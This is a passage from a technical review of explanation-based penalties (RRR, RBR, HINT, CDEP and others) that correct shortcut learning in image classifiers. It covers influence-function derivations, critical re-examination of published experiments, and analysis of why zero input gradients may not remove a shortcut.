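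Write $w$ for the weights, $\ell(x, w)$ for the loss on an example with input $x$, and $R(w)$ for the average loss over $N$ training examples. Ideally, training stops where $R$ is lowest and its gradient is therefore zero. If the input of one example changes from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the gradient at the old weights is no longer exactly zero, so the weights must move until it is. How far they move depends on two tables of second derivatives:

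$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 R}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}, \qquad M_{id} = \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w_i\,\partial x_d}$$

$H$ is the *Hessian* of the average loss, with a row and a column for every weight. It describes the loss's curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. $M$ is the *mixed derivative* of one example's loss, with a row for every weight and a column for every input feature. Each entry measures how much a change in one feature changes the gradient of that example's loss with respect to one weight.

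If the weights move by $\Delta$, the gradient of $R$ changes by about $H\Delta$. The altered example changes it by about $M\delta/N$. These changes must cancel:

$$H\Delta + \frac{1}{N}M\delta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta = -\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}M\delta$$

The inverse Hessian converts a change in the gradient into a change in the weights. The less the loss curves in a given direction, the further the weights have to move in that direction for the same change in the gradient.

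A model with one weight shows how accurate the estimate can be. Let the prediction be $wx$ and the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, and suppose that all ten training examples have $x = y = 1$. The best weight is 1, and both $H$ and $M$ equal 1. If $x$ rises to 1.1 in one example, the formula predicts that the weight will change by −0.0100, while solving for the best weight again gives a change of −0.0108. Altering a redundant example can therefore change the model even though removing it would leave the weight at 1, the value the other nine examples already give.

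To turn the movement of the weights into a score for each feature, Koh and Liang look at its effect on a test example. Let $v$ be the gradient of the test example's loss with respect to the weights. The test loss changes by about $v^\top\Delta$, so the scores are the entries of

$$-v^\top H^{-1}M$$

leaving out the factor $1/N$. This is a list with one number for each feature of the training example. A large number means that altering this feature during training would have noticeably changed the loss on the test example.

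The Hessian makes the calculation computationally intensive. Shao and colleagues' network for the toy colours had one hidden layer of 30 neurons and about 2,300 weights, so its Hessian has about 5.5 million entries. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full Hessian by computing only its products with vectors, and they approximate the inverse from many such products. Each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

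Another experiment left out the inverse Hessian when estimating influence in a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 then appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful, although many of the training 7s were harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian, any two images with the same label appear to pull on the weights in similar ways.

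### How reliable the estimates are

The derivation assumes that the weights have reached the minimum of a loss shaped like a single bowl. Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a classifier with such a loss by retraining it without each of the 500 most influential MNIST images, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss on a test image matched closely. The assumption fails for neural networks, whose losses have many valleys and flat directions.

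Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on a range of networks. They measured the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects. A rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For a very small network trained on iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. When they widened the hidden layer from 8 neurons to 50, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell considerably in a network of eight layers, where the loss curved more sharply. On ImageNet, even the effects they measured by retraining were noisy.

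Redundant rules can cause this kind of failure. In the two-weight example from the section on RRR, both features equal the label in every training example, so the loss does not change if one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. Without weight decay, the loss has no curvature in that direction, so its Hessian has no inverse. With weight decay of strength $b$, the curvature is $2b$, and the inverse Hessian divides by it. For the same predictions, reducing weight decay tenfold makes the estimated shift between the two features ten times larger. An influence function is therefore most sensitive, and hardest to compute, in the direction that determines which rule the model uses.

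Another problem is that the most influential examples may be unusual. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) looked up the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images of everyday objects. They found only 4,869 different training images, and the network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.51 on these. Many were outliers or had wrong labels. When Barshan and colleagues divided each example's influence by its effect on the whole model, they found 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.93.

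Recent work is more precise about when influence estimates can be trusted. Some methods follow the weights through the steps of training, so they don't need the inverse Hessian at the end. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyzes these methods and finds that the learning rate and the number of steps are the main causes of error in the basic algorithm.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how much the number of steps matters. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, then calculated how slightly changing the weight of each block of training data would affect the final loss. Over a full run, the numbers in this calculation grew too large for the computer and left about 45% of the blocks without a usable score, so the researchers repeated it with a cap on the gradients. They checked the results by removing blocks and retraining.

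| What they calculated | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| Effect over a full training run, with capped gradients | 0.17–0.22 |
| Effect over 100 steps, larger model | 0.86–0.99 |
| Product of two loss gradients at a single point in training | Near zero |

Over a full run, the capped scores therefore predicted the results of retraining little better than chance. The rankings of individual blocks did not carry over to runs with different random seeds, although broader patterns between types of data did. The last row of the table matters for RBR because multiplying the two gradients is the same as using an influence function without the inverse Hessian.

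Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, treat influence as a statistical test that accounts for the randomness of training. They report that their method reliably detected examples deliberately planted in the data used to tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate model to predict the measured effects of groups of examples. The model matches the best gradient-based methods and, once trained, is nearly 100 times more efficient.

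The classical formula can also fail when training must stay within a strict limit. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (Wang, Rockafellar and Ban, 2026) gives an example with two weights whose squares may add up to at most 0.5. The best weights are (0.5, 0.5). Removing one of the three data points moves them to about (0.63, 0.32), but the formula predicts (0.75, 0.5), which breaks the limit. RRR and RBR use a penalty instead of a strict limit, so this failure need not affect them.

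*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, still describes influence functions as a useful diagnostic, for example to reveal that a prediction depends on background or lighting. According to the same work, the approximation can fail when retraining would change the weights a lot. Switching from one redundant rule to another may require such a large change. Most of the tests above also removed whole examples, so they provide little direct evidence about the effect of altering a single feature, which RBR uses.

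### From influence function to penalty

Shao and colleagues simplify the influence function considerably. They leave out the test example, since the test set is not available during training. They also replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Their reason is that they mainly want to know which changes to a training example would alter the model most, and they consider the mixed derivative sufficient for that. Adding up its entries over all the weights gives one number for each feature $d$ of each example $n$:

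$$h_{nd} = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \ell_n}{\partial w_i\,\partial x_{nd}}$$

They multiply this number by RRR's input gradient $g_{nd}$, apply the mask and square the result:

$$\lambda\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,h_{nd}\,g_{nd}\right)^2$$

The rest of the loss consists of cross-entropy and weight decay, as in RRR.

Without the inverse Hessian, the mixed derivative describes how altering a feature of a training example would change the next gradient descent step on that example, rather than estimating where retraining would end. This is well defined, but it leaves out the rest of the training data and the flat direction between redundant features. Shao and colleagues do not compare their scores with actual retraining.

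Adding up the entries loses more information, because positive and negative entries can cancel. In the two-weight example, let the first feature be the shortcut and the weights be about (0.68, 0.32). The model gives the correct class a probability of 73% and follows the shortcut when the features disagree. For a training example with both features equal to 1, the shortcut's two mixed derivatives are −0.13 and +0.13. These sum to zero, so the RBR penalty is zero even though the shortcut has more than twice the weight of the other feature. RRR would still penalise this model. Exact cancellation on every image is unlikely in a network with thousands of weights, but partial cancellation would also weaken the penalty.

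The product also disappears whenever one of its factors does. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $s$ the correct class's lead in logits. The mixed derivative is then

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w_i\,\partial x_d} = (1-p)\left[p\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial w_i}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_d} - \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial w_i\,\partial x_d}\right]$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks as the network becomes confident in the right answer. RRR's gradient has its usual factor, $1-2p$. The two penalties scale with the squares of these factors, which the table shows.

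| Probability of the correct class | Factor in RRR | Factor in RBR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.0064 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |

RBR is therefore strongest on examples that the network gets wrong and very weak on those it classifies correctly with confidence. If a network has already fitted the training images by using the shortcut, the penalty may be too weak to change its rule. The same factor may explain a plot by Shao and colleagues that compares the two kinds of explanation for points on a plane. The input gradients are large over much of the plane, whereas the product is concentrated near the decision boundary. Shao and colleagues regard this as a clearer description of the model, but it also means that the penalty is weak away from the boundary.

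These factors make it hard to choose $\lambda$ in advance. Shao and colleagues used values from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{8}$ for RBR and from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{3}$ for RRR, generally chosen so that the penalty matched the cross-entropy in size.

### A sign that disappears

Shao and colleagues allow three values in the mask. According to their text, a 1 discourages the network from using a feature, a 0 leaves the feature alone, and a −1 encourages the network to use it. The printed formula cannot encourage use, because the mask is inside the square. Since $(-1)^2 = 1$, a feature marked −1 gets the same penalty as one marked 1.

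This could matter for the photographs, where Shao and colleagues marked the unwanted region with 1s and everything else with −1s. With such a mask, the printed formula penalises every pixel equally and so does not single out the shortcut. The main toy colour experiment is unaffected because its masks contain only 0 and 1.

The calculation used in the original experiments may have differed from the formula. Moving the mask outside the square would restore the sign, but the network could then lower its loss without limit by increasing its scores on the features marked −1. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) restates the RBR loss with masks of only 0s and 1s. Three of the four researchers had also worked on RBR. Their version avoids the problem but does not show how the original experiments handled a −1.

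### Tests on artificial data

Shao and colleagues tested both RRR and RBR on the toy colour images, first penalising the corners and then training new networks with the top-middle pixels penalised instead. In the 25 test images mentioned earlier, the marks on the most important pixels moved to whichever of these regions was not penalised. With RRR, the marks in some images missed the permitted rule or covered only part of it. Shao and colleagues conclude that RBR makes a network learn better rules.

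The comparison is not quite fair, because they used input gradients to explain the RRR networks and influence scores to explain the RBR networks. The difference could therefore come from the explanation methods rather than the rules the networks learned. Applying both methods to both networks would help to separate these possibilities. They did this for Decoy MNIST, where both penalties moved the important regions from the grey squares towards the digits, and they judged the penalties equally effective.

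They measured learning speed on Decoy MNIST and on a new version of the toy colours in which each training image also had a patch in a random place whose colour revealed the label. The mask covered all 18 pixels that neither original rule uses, so both the corner rule and the top-middle rule remained available. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can avoid the patch, not whether it can switch between the original rules.

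Without a penalty, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing. With RBR, test accuracy rose and test loss fell in far fewer passes through the data than with RRR. Test accuracy is better evidence than the marked pixels that the networks learned a different rule, since the patch no longer helps on the test images. The size of RBR's advantage over RRR may depend on the strength of each penalty, which Shao and colleagues set separately.

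Each pass takes longer with RBR than with RRR because RBR computes further derivatives. On Decoy MNIST, training took 9 minutes with RBR and 7 with RRR. If both times cover the same number of passes, RBR saves time only when it needs at least 22% fewer of them. The extra time also depends on the implementation and the network, and Friedrich and colleagues later found that RBR took about twice as long as RRR on this dataset.

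Another experiment tested resistance to *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Shao and colleagues set every entry of the mask to 1, so the penalty applied to the whole image. They trained networks with six hidden layers on MNIST and the toy colours, then attacked them with changes of increasing size. The RBR networks lost only a little accuracy, while the RRR and unpenalised networks lost a lot.

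However, Shao and colleagues used a modified version of the fast gradient sign method. The standard version uses the loss gradient to shift every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. They chose the directions using the influence function instead. RBR directly penalises a quantity based on that function, so these directions may have been poorly suited to attacking the RBR networks.

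In the two-weight model, such an attack can move the features in the wrong direction. With weights of (2, 2) and both features equal to 1, the loss gradient is negative for each feature, so a standard attack lowers them. The summed mixed derivative is positive, so an attack that follows it raises both features and makes the model more confident in the correct class. The attack did harm the RRR and unpenalised networks in the experiment, so it was not always misdirected. Testing all the networks with the standard attack would show whether RBR makes them more robust. With either attack, the experiment could not show whether RBR makes a network switch rules, because every pixel was masked.

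### Tests on photographs

For the photographs, Shao and colleagues used VGG-16 networks already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. They penalised the area of the source tag in the horse and dog pictures, which came from PASCAL VOC 2007, and the background in the leaf images. They then repeated the region-randomisation test they had used on the unpenalised networks.

| Images | Region randomised | Desired accuracy | No penalty | RRR | RBR |
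|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs | Tag area | High | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs | Everything else | Low | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves | Background | High | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves | Leaf | Low | 70% | 54% | 51% |

When the tag area was random, both penalties helped the networks to recognise the animals, and RBR helped slightly more. When only the tag area was intact, RRR reduced accuracy from 74% to 65%, whereas RBR increased it from 74% to 76%. By this measure, only RRR made the network rely less on the source tag.

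Shao and colleagues interpret the results more favourably to RBR. They point out that the RBR network, unlike the unpenalised one, was more accurate with the tag area randomised than with everything else randomised. They also note that RRR produced lower accuracies than RBR. But lower accuracy is better on the second test, and the gap between the two tests was larger for RRR (16 percentage points) than for RBR (8).

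The saliency maps gave a different impression. The example maps no longer highlighted the tag with either RBR or RRR, but the RBR maps overlapped more with the horse or its rider, while the RRR maps overlapped little with the animal. Someone who looked only at the maps would probably choose the RBR network, although it could still classify 76% of the images when only the tag area was intact. RBR may have changed the explanation without making the network stop using the tag.

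Alternatively, the RBR network may simply have handled randomised images better, since its accuracy rose on both tests. The printed formula implies a penalty on every pixel for these masks, which might have this effect. The two-point rise could also be due to chance.

RBR did better than RRR on the leaves. It reduced accuracy with the leaf randomised from 70% to 51%, so the background alone had become almost useless to the network. It also raised accuracy with the background randomised from 50% to 62%, which suggests that the network had started to use the leaf. RRR also made the background much less useful, but its accuracy with the background randomised was 54%, close to guessing. In the example maps, RBR highlighted the diseased spots more consistently than RRR did.

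Even so, 62% is only 12 points better than guessing. The unpenalised network reached 82% or 87% on unaltered leaf images (the paper gives both figures). Shao and colleagues do not report the penalised networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so it is unclear how much accuracy the network lost when it stopped using the background.

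## How do the penalties compare in the same tests?

Shao and colleagues compared RBR only with RRR. *A Typology to Explore and Guide Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Friedrich, Schramowski and Stammer, 2022) compared six methods of correcting a model through a person's feedback, using the same networks and data for each. The paper is an earlier version of the study that restated the RBR loss with masks of only 0s and 1s. The accuracies it reports are averages over five training runs.

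### The six methods

RRR penalises input gradients in a marked region, and RBR multiplies those gradients by a score derived from influence functions. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applies the RRR penalty to the network's last convolutional layer, the layer that Grad-CAM maps describe, instead of to the pixels. Friedrich and colleagues call this version RRR-G.

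Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) proposed contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) in *Interpretations are useful*. It works through the network layer by layer and splits each logit into a part due to the marked pixels and a part due to everything else. The penalty grows with the part due to the marked pixels.

In HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), a person instead marks the region that the network should use, and the loss grows with the squared difference between this mask and the network's Grad-CAM map.

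The sixth method, counterexamples, has no explanation penalty. It adds copies of the training images with the same labels but with random values in the marked region, so that the region doesn't predict the label in the copies.

### Test accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues used Decoy MNIST and a harder version, Decoy FashionMNIST, which puts the same grey squares on small pictures of clothing. For both, they trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image. They used VGG-16 for their third dataset, ISIC19, which contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, some with a coloured patch next to the lesion.

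| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy FashionMNIST | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

On both decoy datasets, RRR restored the accuracy the network reached when there were no squares. As in the original Decoy MNIST test, the network had evidently stopped relying on the squares. RBR did slightly better than RRR on the digits and slightly worse on the clothing, so these results give no general reason to prefer RBR. Schramowski and colleagues had found much the same with a fully connected network on the clothing images, where accuracy was 48% without correction, 85% with RRR, 82% with one counterexample per training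 image and 85% with three.

RRR-G and CDEP recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the clothing. They also reached only about 90% training accuracy, compared with 98.7% for RRR, so they may have made it harder for the model to learn the clothing as well as to use the squares.

All these results depend on well-chosen penalty strengths. Friedrich and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to a million on the decoy datasets and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. Someone whose data contains a real shortcut may have no test images without it, and so could not choose the strength this way. This would matter least for RRR, because it worked over the widest range of strengths. Training with RBR, CDEP or HINT sometimes failed completely, and RBR and RRR-G needed a cap on the penalty to keep training stable.

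### Rewarding the right region

HINT did not improve accuracy on the clothing images compared with no correction. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region was not enough to overcome the squares. The two-weight example shows how this can happen. A model with weights of (3, 1) follows the shortcut when the features disagree, and it still does so if a reward for using the other feature doubles that feature's weight to 2.

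HINT's formula slightly discourages using the square, since the mask is zero there. But the square covers only 16 of the 784 pixels, so the penalty stays small if a network matches the mask well on the clothing and badly on the square.

This may not fully explain the poor result. When Friedrich and colleagues gave HINT masks that covered only half of the right region, accuracy on the clothing rose by 21 percentage points. It is hard to see why less information would help so much unless the training was unstable. HINT also worked on the digits, with a strength of 1,000 instead of the 0.1 used for the clothing. The 58.2% therefore shows that a reward can fail to remove a shortcut, but it is weak evidence that rewards usually fail.

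### Why accuracy did not improve on the skin images

The patches in ISIC19 occur beside benign lesions, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion. Friedrich and colleagues removed all images with patches from the main test set, which takes away the shortcut without adding a false cue, as in the Iris-Cancer test. Many benign training images have no patch, so the network also had to learn another way to recognise them. Ignoring patches would change few of its answers on this test set, so accuracy had little room to improve.

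A second test set had the same malignant images, but its benign images all had patches. The unpenalised network scored 93.0% on it, 4.6 points more than on the test set without patches. The gap was 6.1 points with RRR and 14.2 with RBR. Friedrich and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent. However, the benign lesions with patches may be easier to recognise for other reasons. Neither test set contains malignant lesions with patches, which would be conflict examples.

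RRR's Grad-CAM maps also highlighted a different shortcut, the dark corners of some photographs. Friedrich and colleagues count this as a benefit because it revealed a problem they had not known about. It also means a network can replace one unwanted rule with another.

### The wrong-reason score

Friedrich and colleagues proposed a *wrong-reason score* to measure how much of the marked region an explanation highlights. Let $M_d$ be 1 if pixel $d$ is in the region and 0 otherwise. Let $e_d$ be the pixel's importance according to the explanation, after setting negative values to zero and scaling the rest to lie between 0 and 1. The score is

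$$\text{WR} = \frac{\sum_d M_d\,\mathbb{1}[e_d > \alpha]}{\sum_d M_d}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[e_d > \alpha]$ is 1 if the importance exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold can be the average importance over all pixels in the test set. A score of 25% on Decoy MNIST means that 4 of the square's 16 pixels exceed it.

The score doesn't measure how far a pixel's importance exceeds the threshold, and it leaves out negative importance. A pixel that strongly lowers the output when it gets lighter counts as unimportant, so the score can be zero even when some gradients in the square are not.

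| Training on Decoy MNIST | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| RBR | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

Each penalty has its greatest effect on the explanation it uses. RRR reduces the input-gradient score to zero, while RRR-G roughly halves it but nearly eliminates the Grad-CAM score. No method in the table trains on LIME scores, and LIME still highlights about a third of the square in every corrected network.

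The corrected networks' accuracy suggests that they rely on the square less than their LIME scores imply. The unpenalised network lost 20 points of accuracy because of the square. RRR only roughly halved the LIME score, so if reliance were proportional to the score, the RRR network would have lost about 10 points, but it lost none. HINT's LIME score was 53.8%, close to that of the uncorrected network, yet its accuracy on the digits was 96.6%.

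Alternatively, LIME may mark part of the square even when a network hardly uses it. The results with counterexamples support this. That network's training data included copies with random squares, so it was trained directly to ignore the squares. Its accuracy was fully restored, but its LIME score was still 36.9%. LIME hides whole patches, so a patch that has a very small effect or includes part of the digit could put many of the square's pixels above the threshold.

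Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) provide further evidence for this alternative in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, where they penalised several explanations of the same network at once. With RRR, RRR-G and RBR together, the input-gradient score was 0.0% and the Grad-CAM score was 3.5%, but the LIME score was still 27.9%. Test accuracy was 98.3%.

Most of the remaining LIME score is therefore probably noise, though some real influence on the network's confidence is still possible. Computing the LIME score for a network trained without any squares would show how much of the score is noise. Changing only the square's shade and recording how the logits change would measure the remaining influence directly.

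### Faulty masks

People make mistakes when they mark images, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the decoy experiments with three kinds of faulty mask. The first was empty. The second marked a 5 by 3 rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, where there is neither a square nor part of the digit. The third covered only half of the correct region (the digit for HINT, the square for the other methods). The table gives the change in test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected network.

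| Method | Empty mask | Irrelevant area | Half the region | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +1.0 | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| RRR-G | +1.8 | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| RBR | +1.5 | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| CDEP | +3.5 | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT | −0.4 | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Counterexamples | +0.2 | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

Marking an irrelevant area should neither help nor harm. RRR passes this check because its gain of 3.3 points is smaller than the variation between its runs. CDEP fails because it gained almost as much from the irrelevant rectangle as from the correct mask, so the information in the masks can't be what explains its success on Decoy MNIST. RBR's average fell by 22 points, and its runs varied greatly. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training collapsed and left the model guessing.

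RRR worked almost as well with half of the square marked. The network applies the same filters to both halves, so making them less sensitive in one half probably makes them less sensitive in the other too. Counterexamples lack this advantage because the unmarked half keeps its original shade in every copy, and that shade still identifies the digit.

Half masks helped less than whole ones on the clothing images. RRR gained 24 points with half masks and 31 with whole ones, RBR gained 16 and 29, and the counterexamples gained 3 and 29. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that half masks are nearly as good as whole ones, which overstates the results for these images.

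### Few masks and late correction

To find out how many masks each method needs, Friedrich and colleagues provided masks for only a random sample of the training images. Accuracy rose with the number of masks for every method. RRR needed only a few dozen masks for 60,000 images, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

RRR needs surprisingly few masks, given that the square moves between four corners and changes shade. With 36 masks placed at random, only about one in seven batches of 256 images would contain a masked image. The shared filters probably help too, because a penalty in one corner also affects how they respond in the others. A fully connected network has separate weights for each corner and might need more masks. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, which proposes a version of RRR that allows for noise in the gradients, reports good results with masks on 20%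 of the training images. That is far more than a few dozen, but its experiments include larger networks and a dataset derived from medical images.

People often discover a shortcut only after training a model. Friedrich and colleagues imitated this by training networks for 50 passes through the decoy data without correction and then switching on each method. All the methods except CDEP and RBR recovered the lost accuracy. With RRR, accuracy dropped as the penalty suddenly increased, then rose sharply.

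Friedrich and colleagues attribute RBR's failure to its being hard to tune. Another likely reason is that RBR's penalty, unlike RRR's, almost disappears once a network has fitted the training images, as these networks had after 50 passes. RRR's penalty starts close to full strength, which would also explain the sudden jump. This makes RRR the better choice for correcting an existing model, at least on these datasets.

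### When the explanation is part of the training

Choosing between corrected models by their explanations can go wrong, as the wrong-reason scores for the clothing images show. The table lists the networks in order of test accuracy.

| Training on Decoy FashionMNIST | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |
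| RBR | 87.6% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| RRR-G | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| CDEP | 76.7% | 15.9% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| No correction | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| HINT | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Judged by Grad-CAM, RRR-G produced by far the best network, although three others were 9 to 11 points more accurate. RRR-G trains on Grad-CAM maps, so its low score there mainly shows that training reduced the loss. LIME ranks the networks in almost the same order as accuracy does. The rank correlation between a low wrong-reason score and high accuracy is 0.96 for LIME, 0.86 for the input gradient and 0.54 for Grad-CAM. Seven networks are too few to rank the explanation methods in general, but the best guide to accuracy here was LIME, the only one that none of the penalties had used in training. LIME's estimates of how much a network uses the square can be noisy and still help show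 which networks use it more.

Agreement between closely related explanations is weak evidence that a network's rule has changed. In the 2023 follow-up by Friedrich and colleagues, RRR also reduced the score for integrated gradients from 41.3% to 0.0%. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, so a penalty on gradients could be expected to lower this score whether or not the rule had changed.

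The skin image results call for similar caution. RRR halved the input-gradient score for the patches, from 33.2% to 16.6%, but accuracy on images without patches stayed the same and the gap between the two test sets grew. The lower score proves only that the explanation changed, although Friedrich and colleagues treat it as proof that the method works.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this difference between explanation and behaviour more directly. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut: a coloured square, a matching type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the main test. Two of their methods trained on the gradients. One penalised importance outside the clothing, and the other matched the importance map to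 the clothing's outline. Another method added training images of the clothing on a plain background.

The gradient methods increased the share of the explanation on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The plain-background images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less. The gradient methods also improved other gradient-based explanations, but their effect on LIME and other methods that alter the input was weak and inconsistent. Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it.

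These results are compatible with RRR's success on the decoy datasets, because RRR penalises the gradients themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues instead rescaled each importance map before penalising it, so a network could lower the penalty by becoming more sensitive to the clothing without becoming less sensitive to the shortcut. Together, the two studies suggest that a penalty on explanations sometimes changes a network's rule and sometimes changes mostly the explanation. They also suggest that the penalised explanation can't be used to tell which has happened, because an explanation used in training is no longer independent evidence about the model.

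Dembinsky and colleagues therefore also tested their networks on images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut. With ten classes, a network that ignores the shortcut should get about 10% of the shortcut-only images right. This test doesn't depend on any explanation, but it requires knowing what the shortcut is and separating it from the rest of the image.

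## Why can a model keep a rule whose gradient is zero?

An input-gradient penalty measures the slope of a network's output at the training examples. A network can satisfy it by being flat at those points and steep between them. As an illustration, suppose that a shortcut feature $x$ takes only the values 0 and 1, and that a model computes

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3, \qquad f'(x) = 6x(1-x)$$

| Shortcut $x$ | Output | Slope |
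|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The slope of $f$ is zero at both values in the data, $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but $f$ rises from 0 to 1 between them. If class 1 leads by $8f(x) - 4$ logits, the model gives it a probability of 2% when $x = 0$ and 98% when $x = 1$. The RRR penalty is zero at any strength, and so is the RBR penalty, because it multiplies its influence score by the input gradient. The model relies completely on the shortcut without being penalized, because no training example falls where $f$ is steep.

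Two ReLU neurons are enough to do the same:

$$g(x) = 2\max(0,\, x - 0.25) - 2\max(0,\, x - 0.75)$$

At $x = 0$ neither neuron is active. At $x = 1$ both are, and their slopes cancel.

The toy colour images allow a rule with zero gradient because each pixel has one of only four colours. A network's output could be flat at all four and still differ between them. In Decoy MNIST, the grey square has ten shades, so the output would have to be flat at each shade and change between them. A function with that many steps is probably harder to learn than one with a single step, which may help explain why RRR works well there.

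### When flat points are enough

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, studied when zero gradients at the training points stop a model from using a shortcut. They analysed a *Gaussian process*, a method that starts from a probability distribution over functions and predicts with the average of those that fit the data. Their distribution assumes that outputs at two inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ have the correlation

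$$k(x, \tilde{x}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}\right)$$

The *length scale* $\theta_i$ sets how far you must move along feature $i$ before the output can change much, so a large $\theta_i$ means a smooth function. A Gaussian process can treat a slope as one more observation, so we can require the slope along the shortcut to be exactly zero at every training point, which is what a perfectly successful RRR penalty would achieve.

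A small example, which is not from the paper, shows what this requirement does. There are two binary features, and the second is the shortcut. The training set contains (0, 0) with target −1 and (1, 1) with target +1. The table gives the prediction for the conflict example (1, 0), using the same length scale for both features. A model that ignored the shortcut would predict +1, and one that used both features equally would predict 0.

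| Length scale | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.94 |

Without the slope requirement, the prediction is 0 at every length scale. With a short length scale, the requirement flattens the function close to each example and has almost no effect elsewhere. With a long length scale, the function's slope cannot change quickly, so the function also stays flat across the gap between the examples.

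Heo and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the same effect. They do not fix the length scales but give $1/\theta_i^2$ a probability distribution with average $\alpha/\beta$. If the slope along the shortcut $x_2$ is zero at all training points, then shifting the shortcut by $\delta$ changes the output by at least

$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\geq\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right)$$

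where $\Theta$ means "proportional to" and hides a constant. In words, the guaranteed change grows with the size of the shift and with $\alpha/\beta$. To make it small, one must make $\alpha/\beta$ small, which means allowing only very smooth functions.

The theorem is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how much. A low minimum does not prevent a large change, and the derivation assumes that the shift is much smaller than the distance to any training point. The same conclusion holds in the small example without these approximations.

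Heo and colleagues also consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose gradient along the shortcut is zero at every training point. When the shortcut moves away from its training value, some neurons switch on or off, so the neurons' slopes no longer cancel and the output can change. This change can grow with the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay limits that sum, and so limits how much the output can change between the training points.

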